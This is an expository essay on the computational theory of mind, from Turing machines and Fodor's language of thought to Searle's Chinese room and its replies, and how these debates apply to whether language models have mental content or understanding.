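# The computational theory of mind, its main objections, and whether AI systems have mental content

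## What the computational theory of mind claims, and what mental content is

The computational theory of mind is the view that the mind is a computing system and that thinking is a kind of computation. Its supporters mean this literally. When someone works out which train to catch, the brain is computing in the same sense as a pocket calculator doing long division. On most versions of the theory, the material makes no difference, so a silicon machine that carried out the right computations would also be thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Computational Theory of Mind* points out that the everyday word "computer" can be misleading here, because it suggests a general-purpose machine that anyone can reprogram, and few supporters believe that minds are like that.

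The idea that thinking is computation is older than computers, and in the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes already took reasoning to be adding and subtracting. Colombo and Piccinini, in *The Computational Theory of Mind* (2023), trace the idea from Hobbes to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and his collaborator Walter Pitts described the brain as a network of on-off switches. A typical neuron either fires or stays silent. McCulloch and Pitts wrote 1 for firing and 0 for silence, and showed that networks of such units can perform the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. By the 1960s the theory was nearly the standard view in cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists and philosophers.

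The computational theory of mind has always had critics, and many of them have objected to its treatment of meaning. A belief can be about Paris, and what Paris is like makes it true or false. A computation in a machine, though, consists of marks or voltages changing according to rules. Critics have argued that following rules can't by itself make a state be about anything, that whether something computes at all depends on an observer, and that any meanings people find in a machine are ones they put there themselves. Philosophers first made these arguments about imaginary or small programs, but the same arguments now bear on neural networks that hold conversations and write working software.

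### Turing machines and their states

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised computing device, the Turing machine. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol from a finite alphabet, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A finite table of instructions determines every step by giving, for each combination of current state and symbol under the head, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Turing argued that Turing machines can carry out any procedure a person could carry out with pencil, paper and rote rules. He also proved that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other if the other machine's table is written on its tape. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, except that their memory is limited.

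*Classical computationalism* is the version of the theory according to which mental computation loosely resembles a Turing machine's, in that it applies rules to structured symbols. Classical computationalists don't think the brain contains a tape, and they allow for finite memory, simultaneous operations, and some randomness.

The idea that first interested philosophers was the machine state. Block illustrates it in *What is functionalism* with a device much simpler than Turing's, which tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s.

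| Current state | On receiving a "1" |
|---|---|
| S1 | emits "Odd", goes into S2 |
| S2 | emits "Even", goes into S1 |

An engineer could build this from transistors or cogs, and a clerk could do the same job by moving between two chairs. S1 would be a voltage in one case and a chair in another. These share only a role. To be in S1 is to be in some state P for which there is another state Q, such that a "1" received in P produces "Odd" and a move to Q, and a "1" received in Q produces "Even" and a move back to P. The definition mentions only inputs, outputs and other states.

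### Machine functionalism and its failure

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that mental states are states of this sort, a position now called *machine functionalism*. His 1967 paper, which appears in his collected papers as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975), argues against the theory that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. Anyone who holds that theory has to find one physical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could ever be in. The same goes for every other psychological state. If hunger in an octopus differs chemically from hunger in a mammal, the theory is false, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such case exists.

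Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He modelled organisms as *probabilistic automata*, which are like Turing machines except that the table gives probabilities. For each combination of internal state and sensory input, it lists the probability of each next state and each bodily movement. On his account, a creature that can feel pain has a suitable table, which includes something like a ranking of preferences, some capacity to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to the body. Putnam admitted that this was vague. He also noticed that it did not require a purely physical creature, since a body together with a soul could satisfy the table.

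Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, accepted Putnam's case against the brain-state theory but argued against his own machine-table proposal. A machine table lists a finite number of states, but only memory and lifespan limit the number of beliefs a person could have. One can believe that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, and so on, so the table has too few states to match every possible belief. Machine states also have no parts. Believing that P and Q somehow contains the belief that P, but nothing in a list of states S1, S2, S3 corresponds to one state's containing another.

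They also objected that a person can feel one thing and think another at the same moment, while a single automaton is only ever in one state, though they conceded that one could answer this by running several automata side by side. Their other objection was that the table distinguishes states far too finely. If stubbing a toe most often makes one person say "damn" and another say "darn", their pains belong to different types, because a machine state is defined by what it leads to. The difference then spreads backwards through the table to every state that leads to one of these, so two machines that differ anywhere may have no states in common.

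The objections about number and structure seem to me decisive against identifying beliefs with entries in a machine table, but Block and Fodor did not conclude from them that minds do not compute.

Block and Fodor distinguished the states in a machine's table from its computational states. A computational state, in their sense, is any condition of the machine that can be described in terms of its inputs, outputs and table states, such as having just proved a certain theorem. The number of computational states is unlimited, and Block and Fodor thought that psychological states were more like these than like table states.

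### Fodor's representational theory

The string of symbols on a Turing machine's tape has parts and can grow without limit. Jerry Fodor built his theory on strings of this kind. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued that people think in an inner system of symbols, often called Mentalese, with a finite stock of basic symbols that combine into complex ones much as words combine into sentences. The meaning of a complex symbol depends on what its parts mean and how they are combined. A finite brain can therefore have an unlimited range of thoughts, and the same structure would explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

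On this theory, beliefs, desires, hopes and fears, which philosophers call *propositional attitudes*, are relations between a person and an inner sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the schema for belief: a subject S believes that p if and only if S stands in the belief relation to some mental representation P, and P means that p. Someone who hopes that p stands in a different relation to the same representation. By analogy, a computer might store the same sentence in one region of memory for beliefs or in another for hopes. Introspection is not supposed to reveal any of this. The inner sentences are not the words that run through one's head, and Fodor took them to be common to speakers of every language.

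So far this is a theory of what thoughts are. Fodor's account of thinking adds a stronger condition, which he set out in a 1980 paper on "methodological solipsism" that Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. Fodor held that mental processes are *formal*, meaning that they operate on symbols by virtue of something like the symbols' shape, without reference to whether the symbols are true or what they refer to or mean. He conceded that he could not make "formal" precise, because nobody has a complete list of the properties that count as semantic. The condition still implies that two of a person's beliefs can differ in content only if the inner sentences differ in form.

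Fodor's example was a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, which took instructions in English, moved blocks about, and answered questions about what it had done. There were no blocks. Winograd had arranged the machine's memory so that the data were just what they would have been if there had been blocks to perceive and move. All of the program's beliefs, as Fodor put it, were false, and it ran exactly as well as it would have if they had been true. (Whether it had beliefs at all is a question he passed over there.)

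### How a formal rule can preserve truth

If thinking is blind to meaning, it may look like a miracle that it so often makes sense. The classical answer comes from logic, and one small inference is enough to show how it works. All A are B; x is A; so x is B. Suppose a machine's memory holds these two strings:

ALL WHALE MAMMAL

IS MOBY WHALE

The machine also has a rule. It looks for a string that begins with ALL and a string that begins with IS. If the last symbol of the IS string has the same shape as the middle symbol of the ALL string, the machine writes a new string made of IS, the middle symbol of the IS string, and the last symbol of the ALL string, in that order. Here it writes IS MOBY MAMMAL. It only needs to compare and copy shapes, which a few switches can do, and it needs no information about the sea.

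The rule nevertheless never leads from true strings to a false one. Suppose WHALE and MAMMAL each stand for a set, and MOBY stands for an individual. The ALL string is true exactly when everything in the first set is also in the second, and an IS string is true exactly when the individual is in the set. If both original strings are true, Moby is in the set of whales, and everything in that set is in the set of mammals. Moby is therefore in the set of mammals, so the new string is true. The same proof works for any individual and any two sets.

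The choice of rule matters. A machine could just as mechanically go from ALL WHALE MAMMAL and IS REX MAMMAL to IS REX WHALE, even if Rex is a dog. Nineteenth-century logicians, above all Gottlob Frege, had worked out how to find rules that never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and how to state them purely in terms of form. Turing had shown that a machine could follow such rules. Together, these results offer an answer to the question of how rationality is mechanically possible, which had led Descartes to place reason outside the physical world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Computational Theory of Mind* reports Haugeland's slogan for this answer, that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself. *Syntax* here is the form of the symbols and the rules for handling them, and *semantics* is what the symbols mean.

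The account explains valid deduction well, and better than it explains other reasoning. Fodor himself came to doubt that it could cover how people settle on the best explanation of some evidence, because how simple or relevant a hypothesis is seems to depend on everything else one believes and not just on the hypothesis's form. Another worry is that the account leaves meaning with no causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the shadow of a moving car, whose positions follow a regular pattern although none of them causes the next. If form alone does the causing, a desire for water may no more cause the walk to the sink than one position of the shadow causes another. Fodor replied that the desire does cause the walk, and that the formal process is how it does so. The philosopher Tyler Burge has questioned the formal level itself. Psychologists who study vision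 describe its states in terms of what they represent, for example as estimates of an object's size or distance, and Burge finds little sign in their work of a separate description in terms of pure form.

### Neural networks and language models

*Connectionism* is the version of the computational theory in which mental computation is the spread of activity through a network of simple units, or nodes, joined by weighted connections. Each node has a level of activation. A node multiplies the activation of each node that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the total to get its own activation. For example, a node might receive activations of 1.0 and 0.5 over connections with weights 0.8 and −0.4. The total is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. One common function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so with that function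 the node's activation is 0.6.

The behavior of such a network depends on its weights, which people usually set with a training procedure rather than by hand. The best-known procedure, *backpropagation*, measures the gap between the network's output and the correct output, then works backwards from the output nodes to find how each weight should change to narrow the gap. After many small changes, the network may do the task well. In many networks, no single node stands for a dog or a verb. If such a network represents these things at all, it does so in patterns of activity across many nodes.

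Connectionism and classical computation are less opposed than the old debates suggest. An ordinary digital computer can simulate a network, and one can build a Turing-style machine out of a network. Some connectionists wanted to replace the classical account of the mind, while others thought they were describing how a brain might carry out the computations in that account.

A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each token an arbitrary number. For each token in the vocabulary, the model has a *vector*, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors for a text pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer changes the vector at every position, partly by mixing in information from the vectors at earlier positions and partly by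 running the result through nodes like the one above. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in every text, but after a few layers its vector in a sentence about a river will differ from its vector in a sentence about a loan. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability. A program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

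The weights begin as random numbers. During training, the model receives text that people have written, and at each position the procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. Backpropagation then shifts all the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text. They usually then train the model further on feedback from people or automatic checks, so that answers with high scores become more likely.

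Because of this history, language models bear on the argument differently from Winograd's program. Winograd decided what the symbols in his program stood for, but no engineer decides this for the numbers in the middle layers of a language model. Researchers have to investigate whether a pattern in those numbers represents, for example, Paris.

### Intentionality and content

*Intentionality* is the philosophical term for aboutness. Intending to do something is only one example of a state with intentionality; believing something is another. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) begin *Intentionality* by observing that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Franz Brentano, who revived the term in the nineteenth century, held that all mental phenomena have this property and no physical phenomena do.

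Aboutness is an unusual relation because a mental state can be about something that doesn't exist. A person can want a two-ton diamond when there is none, and people have believed in Poseidon. By contrast, one thing can sit on another only if both exist. What a person believes about an object also depends on how they think of it. Cicero and Tully were the same man, yet Tom may believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did.

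The *content* of a state is what it represents, and it determines the conditions under which the state is true, accurate or satisfied. The belief that Paris is crowded is true if Paris is crowded. A visual experience of a red ball ahead is accurate only if there is a red ball ahead, and a desire for chocolate is satisfied if one gets some. Content is more than the things a word or thought picks out. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. The creatures with hearts are the same as the creatures with kidneys, but calling Dolly the sheep a creature with a heart does not mean the same as calling her a creature with kidneys. The name "Zeus" also has content, though it picks out nothing.

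A *vehicle* is the physical item that carries a content. The written sentence "Snow is white" and the spoken sentence "la neige est blanche" are different vehicles with the same content. In a brain, the vehicle might be a pattern of firing neurons, and in a language model it might be a pattern in the vectors. In these terms, Fodor's formality condition is that mental processes respond to vehicles and never directly to contents.

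Most of the dispute about machines depends on one last distinction, between derived and original intentionality. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people who know of Napoleon use them to say that he was exiled there. They have *derived* intentionality, which is aboutness that a thing gets from those who use or interpret it. *Original* intentionality is aboutness that a state has in its own right. Maps and books are about things but are not minds, so Brentano's claim is more plausible if it says that only mental states have original intentionality.

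Dennett and Haugeland describe a drinks machine, built in the United States, that enters a certain internal state when someone inserts a quarter. Sometimes a metal slug puts it into the same state, which we would naturally call a mistake. The machine is then moved to Panama, where for years the quarter-balboa was a coin of the same size, weight and metal. The owners there want balboas, so accepting a quarter is now the mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. What its state means, and which of its responses are errors, depends on what its owners want from it.

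Many people conclude that every artefact, however clever, is in the same position. Dennett and Haugeland call this thought persuasive but say it is not really an argument. They are right, because the drinks machine could have no use of its own for coins even if some other artefact had a use of its own for something. They also suspect that the distinction itself is mistaken, and that human thoughts have no more original meaning than the machine's state does. Settling the matter would require an account of what gives any physical state its content, whether that is its causes, its biological function or its role among other states. The account would also have to say how far content depends on things outside the thinker's head, as *externalists* believe it does.

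### Computation, consciousness and content

One can ask three questions about any system, such as a brain or a language model: whether it computes, whether it is conscious, and whether its states have content. People often confuse these questions.

A language model computes, since engineers designed it to and it runs on digital chips. The theory began with the question of whether the brain computes, and two well-known objections concern only that question, not mental content. One is that Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that human mathematicians can do things no Turing machine can. The other is that an abstract program leaves out the speed and continuity of real thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide agreement that the argument from Gödel fails. Computationalists usually answer the argument from timing by adding to the model how long each step takes.

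Fodor thought that anything that computes has states with content, a view he summed up as "no computation without representation". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts this kind of view with mechanistic accounts, on which a system computes if its parts have the function of manipulating physical states according to a rule, whether or not those states mean anything. Even if Fodor was right, a system that computes might not have content independently of how people interpret it. A calculator's states represent numbers, but perhaps only because people read them that way.

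A system is conscious if it feels like something to be that system. Block and Fodor saw that consciousness raised a separate difficulty for Putnam, because two states might have the same connections to inputs, outputs and other states, yet one might feel like pain and the other like nothing. Colombo and Piccinini therefore distinguish strong versions of the computational theory, which cover consciousness, from weaker ones, which cover only capacities such as perception and reasoning. It is not obvious that mental content requires consciousness. Psychologists hold that the visual system estimates depth without our being aware of it, and those estimates can be wrong.

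Even perfect reasoning by a machine does not settle what its symbols mean, if anything. The strings about Moby can also be read as arithmetic, with WHALE standing for the multiples of four, MAMMAL for the even numbers and MOBY for the number 12. On this reading, both original strings are still true, and so is the string the machine derives from them by the same rule. A formal rule like this one preserves truth on every reading of the symbols, so its success cannot show which reading is right, or whether the symbols mean anything to the machine.

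## The Chinese room: whether running a program can produce understanding

The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) made the best-known argument against the computational theory of mind. It relies on the fact that formal rules apply to symbols regardless of what the symbols mean. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined carrying out a computer program by hand. He argued that in this way he could answer questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker without understanding any of them.

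### Schank's program

Searle was responding to a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had built to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader will infer that he didn't. If the man is instead pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, any reader will infer that he did. Schank's program could answer correctly in both cases because its programmers had given it a "script", a store of symbols encoding what usually happens in restaurants.

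Searle objected to *strong AI*, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the stories and that its program explains how people understand them. He did not object to *weak AI*, the use of such programs as tools for testing psychological theories.

To test the claim, he imagined himself in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. Someone passes in a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch by their shapes. A third batch follows, with further rules for which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the English rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers. The rules are so good, and he becomes so practised, that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He is also given stories in English and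 answers questions about them. From outside, his answers in both languages look equally good, but he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese.

Searle concluded that Schank's computer understands nothing, since it has nothing that he lacks in the room. He was more cautious about the claim that programs explain human understanding. He admitted that he had not ruled out that understanding English is just more symbol manipulation, and said only that nobody had given him a reason to believe it.

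### The narrow argument and the wider one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes a narrow argument about the room from a more general one that Searle published in 1984. The narrow argument is roughly this:

1. If strong AI is true, some program for conversing in Chinese gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
2. Searle could run any such program without coming to understand Chinese.
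3. So strong AI is false.

The wider argument concerns minds in general.

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
4. So no program, by itself, amounts to a mind or guarantees one.

The room is meant to support the third line of the wider argument. The four best-known replies mostly concern the narrow one.

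| Reply | What its defenders deny |
|---|---|
| Systems | Narrow premise 2. The man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only part of what runs the program. |
| Virtual mind | Narrow premise 1. Running the program could create a mind that understands, even if the thing running it understands nothing. |
| Robot | Neither premise. They deny that the result carries over to a computer with the right causal links to the world. |
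| Brain simulator | Narrow premise 2, for a program that copies the activity of a Chinese speaker's brain. |

Other critics dispute the claim that programs are purely formal, because a running program is a physical process with causes and effects. Dennett points out that the claim is true of a program sitting on a shelf, but that program can't add. The philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

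Searle had an answer available. A recipe calls for flour and butter, whereas a program calls for no material in particular. The same program could run on silicon or on water pipes, so it can't guarantee any property that depends on the material. This is right, but it helps him only if understanding does depend on the material and not on how the causes are organised. (In the 1990s he went further and claimed that whether a thing computes at all depends on an observer.)

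### The systems reply and the memorised rulebook

According to the systems reply, Searle is wrong to look for understanding in the man alone, because the man is only one part of a larger system that understands Chinese. He does the job of a computer's central processor, and the system also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper.

Searle replied that the man could memorise all of it. He would then do every step in his head and could even work outdoors, but he still wouldn't know which symbol refers to hamburgers. If he doesn't understand, Searle argued, neither does the system, because the system is now just a part of him.

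That last step doesn't follow, because part of a person may do something that the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of someone catching a cricket ball. A module in the catcher's brain may solve equations that the catcher couldn't solve on paper.

Searle anticipated the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He thought they were nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He accused his opponents of simply insisting that the system must understand. The accusation is fair against anyone who thinks correct answers prove understanding, but Searle gives no more argument for his own assumption that the Chinese subsystem doesn't understand.

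Searle had a better objection to the systems reply. A stomach has input, output and, at some level of description, a program in between. If these are enough for understanding, stomachs may understand too. Defenders of the reply therefore need to explain which systems qualify. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) similarly objects that they credit the room with understanding without defining understanding or proposing a way to measure it, so Searle can always answer that it isn't *real* understanding.

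### The virtual mind reply

Defenders of the virtual mind reply think that a running program might produce a mind distinct from both the man and the room. Similarly, a games console can run a game with one clever character and one stupid one without being clever or stupid itself.

The philosopher David Cole developed this reply by imagining a conversation about something other than restaurants. Someone outside writes, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will express some other set of memories and opinions, and won't describe Searle's height or breakfast. One program might answer in Chinese as one person and in Korean as another, each denying that it knows the other's language. The two can't be identical to each other, so Cole infers that neither is identical to Searle.

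The philosopher Tim Maudlin likewise held that Searle had done nothing to rule out two separate minds in one physical system. Haugeland accused Searle of confusing levels of description. When Searle imagines memorising the rulebook, Haugeland argued, he is asking what it would be like to consciously carry out the steps that implement some *other* mind, and there is no reason why the implementer should share that mind's thoughts.

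The physicist Roger Penrose imagined a room the size of India, with the population doing the calculations, and could not believe that a disembodied understanding would arise from their work without affecting anyone's own consciousness. His objection appeals to implausibility, and a defender can dismiss it. Cole's evidence is also limited. The answers about breakfast show that if anyone understands the Chinese, it isn't Searle, but not that anyone does understand it. A character in a novel can have a different height and different opinions from the novelist without understanding anything.

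The reply still seriously weakens the narrow argument, because if Searle wouldn't notice a second mind, his failure to notice one is no evidence that there isn't one.

### The robot reply

Some critics agree that the computer in the room understands nothing, but think that a computer in a robot, with cameras to see and limbs to act, could understand. Their reason is that most people know what hamburgers are because they have seen, cooked or eaten them.

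Searle first pointed out that anyone who says the robot needs its links to the world has conceded that thinking isn't just symbol manipulation. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from its camera, and some of those he hands back move its legs, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are just more symbols to match.

Fodor accepted in 1980 that running the right program isn't enough for having beliefs. He thought a computer would also need the right causal connections to the world, and that Searle had shown only that one such connection, through a man who shuffles symbols, isn't the right one. Fodor admitted that nobody yet knew which connections were right, and philosophers have since proposed several competing theories.

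*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) sides with Searle and compares his answer with a recent argument against what Lerchner calls the "transduction fallacy". The paper describes a signal, such as five volts in a circuit, as a physical event that causes a definite response in a suitably arranged system. But a nerve impulse from the eye also fits this description, so the description alone can't explain why a camera's signals contribute nothing to meaning while the eye's contribute a great deal.

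### The brain simulator reply

Schank's program may have been the wrong one. Suppose another program simulates, neuron by neuron, what happens in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. Denying that this program produces understanding seems close to denying that she understands.

In another version of the thought experiment, Searle has the man in the room operate a huge arrangement of water pipes instead of handling symbols. The pipes have a connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to turn, and eventually the Chinese answers come out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He said the simulation copies the pattern of neuron firings but leaves out the brain's causal power to produce mental states.

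The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this case rests on different evidence from the original. Searle could originally report that he understood nothing, but here he only operates valves, and the verdict rests on a feeling that waterworks can't think. Leibniz had a similar reaction when he imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. He thought a visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would find only squirts of chemicals, and brains do understand, so the feeling is a poor guide to whether a system understands.

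The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a harder case, in which chips with the same inputs and outputs gradually replace a person's neurons. Pylyshyn wrote that if Searle is right, the person will keep talking as before but at some point stop meaning anything by it. The encyclopedia describes a variation in which surgeons replace a failing neuron in a man named Otto with an artificial one that Searle operates by radio from his room. As more neurons fail, Searle takes over more of them. Searle might say that Otto's understanding gradually fades, but Otto would still insist that he understood perfectly well.

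Searle argued that running a program isn't enough to produce understanding. He allowed that beings without neurons, such as Martians made of different stuff, might understand, and he took this to be an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

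The comparison with rain doesn't settle the question, because chess seems to work differently. In the 1940s Turing wrote a chess program for a person to follow on paper, and that person didn't need to know how to play. If someone followed it and made good moves against an opponent, it would be odd to say that the game was only simulated. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is like rain or like chess in this respect.

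### Block's lookup machine

Searle's argument applies to every program. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes a narrower point, using a single, very unintelligent machine. Block argues against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The idea is that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

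The number of strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour is very large but finite. A large team could go through them, keep those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps in the manner of Block's Aunt Bertha, and record them on tape for a machine to search. When a questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that start with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, the machine finds a string that starts with ABC and types its fourth sentence.

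Block's machine would hold a sensible conversation for an hour, but he judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance. Block compared the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other. The comparison also applies to a person who memorised Chinese responses without knowing Chinese.

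Nobody could build Block's machine. By his rough estimate there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's test might use a hundred of them, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, counts against it. This is hard to accept, because Block stipulated that everything the machine types is sensible.

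Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. This rules out one kind of inner process but doesn't require every thinker to work as humans do. He also allowed that a machine with general methods of learning and problem solving could have an intelligence of its own.

This lets defenders of the systems reply exclude the stomach by requiring a particular kind of inner organisation. It also raises the question, which Searle left open, of what the rulebook contains. If it is a list of questions and answers, nearly everyone can agree that nothing in the room understands. But a questioner may ask for the sum of any two numbers. As *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* argues, a finite list can't cover every case, so the rulebook needs a procedure that works on new ones.

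### Whether understanding requires consciousness

In the original room, Searle knows by introspection that he understands no Chinese. The philosopher Larry Hauser objected that it might only *seem* to him that he doesn't. This objection has little force if understanding is something that its owner can always become aware of, and Searle later defended a view of this sort. He held that a state has original intentionality only if it is at least potentially conscious. ("Potentially" allows for the beliefs that people keep while they are asleep.)

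The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has some sympathy for the robot reply because he thinks that symbols get their connection to things through sensing and acting. But he argues that a robot with all the right connections could still lack the feeling of understanding.

There are good reasons to tie understanding to consciousness. Hearing a sentence in a familiar language feels very different from hearing it as noise. Conscious thought also seems to determine what it is about. The strings about Moby can be read as being about whales or about even numbers, but someone thinking about whales doesn't need an interpreter to rule out the numbers. If consciousness does determine what a thought is about, it supplies what formal rules leave out.

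Suppose someone hears "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and answers "12", but has the conscious experience of understanding a question about 10 and 14. Everything the person says and does fits the question about 5 and 7. It seems that the person understood that question and that the experience made no difference. Dennett accuses Searle of conflating the claim that syntax can't produce meaning with the claim that it can't produce *awareness* of meaning.

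Most theories of belief, like Dennett's, do not make consciousness necessary, according to the survey in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). If intelligent aliens arrived, people could plausibly learn what the aliens believed and wanted while remaining unsure whether they had experiences. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is an exception, since he counts dispositions to have certain experiences as part of believing something. Even on his account, an unconscious system that otherwise had the right dispositions could be a borderline believer.

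If mental content can exist without consciousness, a language model might have beliefs about Paris without having any experiences. Researchers could look for evidence of content in how the model's internal states work and what they are connected to, but that evidence would not show that the model could suffer. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Deflating Deflationism*, treating beliefs and desires as "metaphysically undemanding" but urging more caution about consciousness.

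If meaning requires consciousness, no such research could show that a model means anything until someone had established that it was conscious, or could be. Even then, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests, AI systems would have goals and representations in a weaker sense, as thermostats do. But Searle thought that any theory on which thermostats have beliefs was false for that very reason.

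### A language model in the room

Suppose the rulebook is replaced by binders containing the weights of a language model. The operator receives a question in Chinese, does all the model's arithmetic by hand, and rolls dice to pick each token of the answer. If the model has a hundred billion weights, each token takes roughly a hundred billion multiplications, which would take the operator over three thousand years at one per second without sleep.

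Several critics thought that the room's slowness misleads people. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the Chinese room argument to waving a magnet in a dark room and concluding, because no light appears, that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The psychologist Steven Pinker added that the magnet's waves are too slow to see. Maudlin disagreed with the critics who made speed essential to thought, arguing that if aliens processed information a thousand times faster than people do, that wouldn't show that people don't understand their own languages.

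The most obvious change from 1980 is that the instructions no longer contain anything specific to Chinese. The same multiplication and addition would produce French if the binders held different numbers. Schank's team wrote down what happens in restaurants, so Searle could plausibly say that any aboutness in the program came from its programmers and users. A language model's weights come from training, so any aboutness can't be attributed to its programmers in the same way, but it could still be attributed to its users and the people who wrote the training text.

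The Churchlands and the philosopher Andy Clark agreed with Searle about programs like Schank's but expected more of connectionist networks, which include language models. Language models are also unlikely to be lookup tables like Block's machine. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that tests of how models handle new cases make the lookup-table view highly implausible, at least for the tasks it considers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from research into models' inner workings. This removes one reason for denying that language models understand, though a system can fail to understand without being a lookup table.

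The operator still learns no Chinese from three thousand years of arithmetic. Searle meant his argument to cover any program, and a network running on digital chips is carrying out a program. This version of the room should therefore persuade anyone who accepted the original, but it gives no new reason for doubt to those who thought the man's ignorance was irrelevant.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field "deeply divided" on whether language models understand what they read and write. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) applies Searle's argument to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It argues that transformers capture statistical relations among tokens but have no access to what the tokens refer to. Many current models also take in images, so this description no longer fits all of them, although Searle would have counted the images as more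 symbols.

*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues instead that words have meaning only if the right kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that models can't have such intentions. It rejects the suggestions that models borrow their meanings by deferring to human usage and that relations among concepts are enough for meaning. It accepts that people can learn truths from what models produce. The claim about intentions is the weak point, because an intention is itself a state with content, so whether models can have intentions is part of the dispute.

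Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that the charge of "no semantics" was arguably true of the AI of 1980, but that language models do have a way of mapping words onto meanings. Searle's defenders can reply that the mapping only relates words to more numbers. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further. Their "Whole Hog Thesis", quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), is that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans, that knows, believes and desires things. The paper agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical views build in assumptions about human beings, but says that they leave important questions unexplored.

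Grzankowski and colleagues defend the more modest view that a system which converses coherently should be presumed to have a mind until someone gives a good reason to think otherwise. Searle had agreed that people would naturally credit a humanlike robot with a mind, but thought they should stop once they learned that it ran on a formal program. Grzankowski and colleagues reply to arguments of this kind that a causal account of how a model produces its answers rules out a mind only if one already assumes that such causes can't amount to one. They also caution against reading too much into odd failures. Models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

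Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a language model to be intelligent. That may be true of the social and moral questions that concern him, such as when to take a model's output at face value. But people's taking a model to be intelligent doesn't settle whether there is any understanding behind its output. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning them into questions. Block recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

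## The rock and the wall: whether everything computes everything

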